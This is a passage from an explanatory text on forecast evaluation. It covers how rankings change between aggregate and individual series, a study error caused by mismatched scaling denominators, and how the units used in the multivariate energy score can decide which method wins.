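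The comparison was repeated on the M5 sales data with seven simple methods. A method like the company's ranked first on the total for all stores and last on the individual series. On Australian tourism data, where the individual series are already smooth, it again fell from first to last, but only one of the six other methods was significantly better.

Pooling the individual customers hides differences too. Islam and Mohammed sorted the customers into four classes by how regular their spending was. DeepAR, the neural network that won the pooled ranking, came first in only two classes, and two other methods led one each. Islam and Mohammed also redrew the customers at random 2,000 times, and the company's method came 23rd in 1,992 of the draws. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on a few customers, but it changed completely when they ranked the methods on the total instead.

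Scaled scores are comparable only if they use the same divisor, as a mistake in one study shows. The study tested a rule that, for each customer, averages the forecasts of the three methods with the smallest past errors. The error measure was a method's root mean squared error divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast. For the rule alone, the first run divided by the naive forecast's mean absolute error, which is smaller. This made the rule's scores too high, so it appeared to do much worse than always using the company's method. After the correction, the rule scored 0.724 on average and the company's method 0.946.

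To reverse that order, the mistake must have raised the rule's average score by more than 31%. With normally distributed errors, it would have raised the score by only 25%. But many customers spend irregularly, which widens the gap between the two denominators. If a naive forecast is exactly right in nine months and off by 10 in the tenth, its mean absolute error is 1 and its root mean squared error is 3.16. Islam and Mohammed point out that the wrong result did not look absurd. A scaled score has no unit, so readers can't tell from the score alone that the denominator is wrong.

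### Scoring several variables at once

Instead of scoring each variable and then combining the scores, one can score all the variables together. The energy score, which extends the CRPS to several values at once, does this:

$$\mathrm{ES}(F, y) = \mathbb E\,\|X - y\| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\|X - X'\|$$

Here $y$ lists the observed values of all the variables, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Using this norm makes the score sensitive to whether a forecast gets the relation between the variables right, but the norm adds squares in different units.

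For single-valued forecasts, the energy score is the distance between the forecast and the observation. A's errors of 4 kg and 10 mg/dL give √(16 + 100) = 10.8, and B's errors of 2 kg and 20 mg/dL give √(4 + 400) = 20.1, so A seems nearly twice as good. With weight in grams, A gets 4,000 and B gets 2,000, and the cholesterol errors have practically no effect. Dividing each variable by a fixed scale before computing the distances removes this dependence on units. With standard deviations of 8 kg and 40 mg/dL as the scales, both methods get 0.56. The score stays proper if the organisers fix the scales in advance, but their choice of scales can decide the winner, as it can with the mean scaled score.

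The same problem arises when fitting a model to several kinds of measurement. In *Generative Atmospheric Super-Resolution from Heterogeneous In Situ Observations through Composable Interfaces*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) reconstruct 13 atmospheric variables from weather balloons, aircraft and ground stations. Geopotential varies by thousands of m²/s², while humidity, in kilograms of water per kilogram of air, varies by thousandths. They therefore subtract each variable's long-run mean and divide by its standard deviation before pooling the squared differences between the reconstruction and the measurements.

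Xu and colleagues compute the percentage change in RMSE for each variable and take the arithmetic mean. Adding aircraft and ground station measurements to the balloon measurements lowered the RMSE over the United States by 9.24% on average. The same kind of average made A and B each look 25% worse than the other, but it can't mislead in that way here because the RMSE fell for all 13 variables. The fuller set of measurements would rank first with any positive weights, and the averaging method affects only the size of the improvement.
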